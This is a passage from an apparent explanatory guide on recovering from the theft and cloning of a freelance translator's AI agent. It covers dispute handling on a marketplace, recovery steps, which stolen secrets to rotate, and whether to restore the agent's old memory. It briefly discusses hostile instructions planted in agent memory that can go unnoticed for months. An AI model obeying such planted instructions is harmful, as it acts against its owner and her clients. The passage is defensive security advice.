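To check anything, call me on the number you had before Monday.
```

She should call her regular clients and send the notice to the rest. The 12 people who hired the clone need a separate message through the marketplace, explaining that the thief took their advance payments and how to claim a refund.

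The marketplace could also keep the clone's jobs on Maya's record, mark them as disputed and leave their reviews out of her average, so that her rating stays at 4.9 instead of falling to 4.75. Deleting the jobs would hide a real fraud from the people who lost money, and counting the reviews would punish Maya for something she didn't do.

A dishonest translator could exploit this by claiming a theft whenever he got bad reviews. The marketplace could reduce the risk by requiring evidence, such as a login from an unfamiliar server or a report to the payment service. It could also exclude every review from the affected period, good or bad, so nobody could choose which ones to drop. Maya would then lose credit for any good work the original did on Monday and Tuesday, but this is a minor loss.

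An owner's older ratings should carry over to the restored agent, because she is still responsible for the work and still loses income if it is bad. The case for this is weaker if she starts again with a different model and no memory. A restaurant keeps its reviews when it hires a new chef, but diners would like to know about the change. The marketplace could show the date on which she replaced the agent and let clients decide how much weight to give the earlier jobs.

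A carried-over score would mean much less on Moltbook. Wiz pointed out that write access to the database cast doubt on all posts, votes and karma from the exposure period. Maya's marketplace can identify the 12 jobs to dispute, but Moltbook may have had no way to separate earned karma from edited karma.

### Maya's recovery in order

1. **Wednesday, 09:00.** Maya turns off the computer in her study. From her phone, she takes back her mailbox with the printed code, and then withdraws the stolen credentials.
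2. **Wednesday morning.** She reports the theft to her payment service and the marketplace, calls her editor and other regular clients, and sends the notice to everyone else.
3. **Wednesday afternoon.** She has someone copy the disk without starting the computer normally, in case she later has to prove that there was malware. She then reads the agent's files as plain text on another device and lists every secret in them.
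4. **Thursday.** She erases the computer and reinstalls the operating system, OpenClaw and any plug-ins from their official sources. She creates new device keys in the security chip and prints new recovery codes.
5. **Friday.** She restores the persona and the memory she has checked, and starts the agent with access to the model but to none of her accounts. She corrects its list of unfinished tasks.
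6. **The following week.** She lets the agent read her mail, then write drafts, and then send them. It gets access to payments last, with her approval required for each new payee.

The list of secrets from Wednesday afternoon probably takes the most work. The thief may have sold the files or may still be reading them, so she has to treat everything in them as public. Removing a secret from the restored memory prevents it from leaking again but leaves the stolen copy just as useful.

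| In the stolen memory | What Maya can do |
|---|---|
| Her own passwords and API keys | Replace them and keep the new ones out of the agent's notes |
| A client's password for a shared folder | Ask the client to change it |
| Answers to security questions | Replace them with random answers, stored in a password manager |
| How and when she sends invoices | Change the routine and tell clients that she will confirm any new bank details by phone |
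| Her rates | Little, until she next changes them |
| A client's divorce | Warn the client, because **nothing can make it private again** |

She should also stop treating knowledge of past jobs as proof that she or her agent sent a message. If the editor wants a quick check, the two of them can agree on a code word by phone and never write it down where the agent can read it.

### Restoring the old agent or starting a new one

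Maya could avoid much of this checking by starting again with a blank agent, which would have no planted instructions, no forgotten passwords in its notes and no old tasks to repeat. The thief would also be less able to predict how it handles invoices. But it would have no record of which clients pay late, which terms the publisher prefers or what Maya promised last month. The clone would then have more information about her business than her own agent did. She would have to teach the new agent again, and it would make mistakes that the old one had stopped making.

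A full restoration brings that knowledge back within a day or two. It makes sense if she has a version history that the malware couldn't reach and can account for every change since the last version she trusts. Without such a history, she would be trusting a year of notes, mostly written by the agent, that the malware could have edited. The results for Opus suggest that a hostile instruction hidden among them could go unnoticed for months.

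A better compromise for her is to write a new, short persona file with new procedures and give the agent its old memory as reference material. The agent could look up a client's preferred terminology in the old memory, but it would take instructions only from the new file. Gadgil and colleagues recommend a similar separation, in which less trusted files can supply facts but can't override the rules. If the harness relied only on a written instruction to maintain this separation, the agent might still obey something in the old notes. The payment service should therefore keep enforcing the limits on new payees and spending.

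Whether the restored agent is the same one depends on which of the earlier accounts of identity its owner accepts, but her clients mainly need to know which agent she has authorised. If she later finds a planted line in the old notes, she can delete the reference folder that holds them and keep the agent, although it would have to ask her again which clients pay late.
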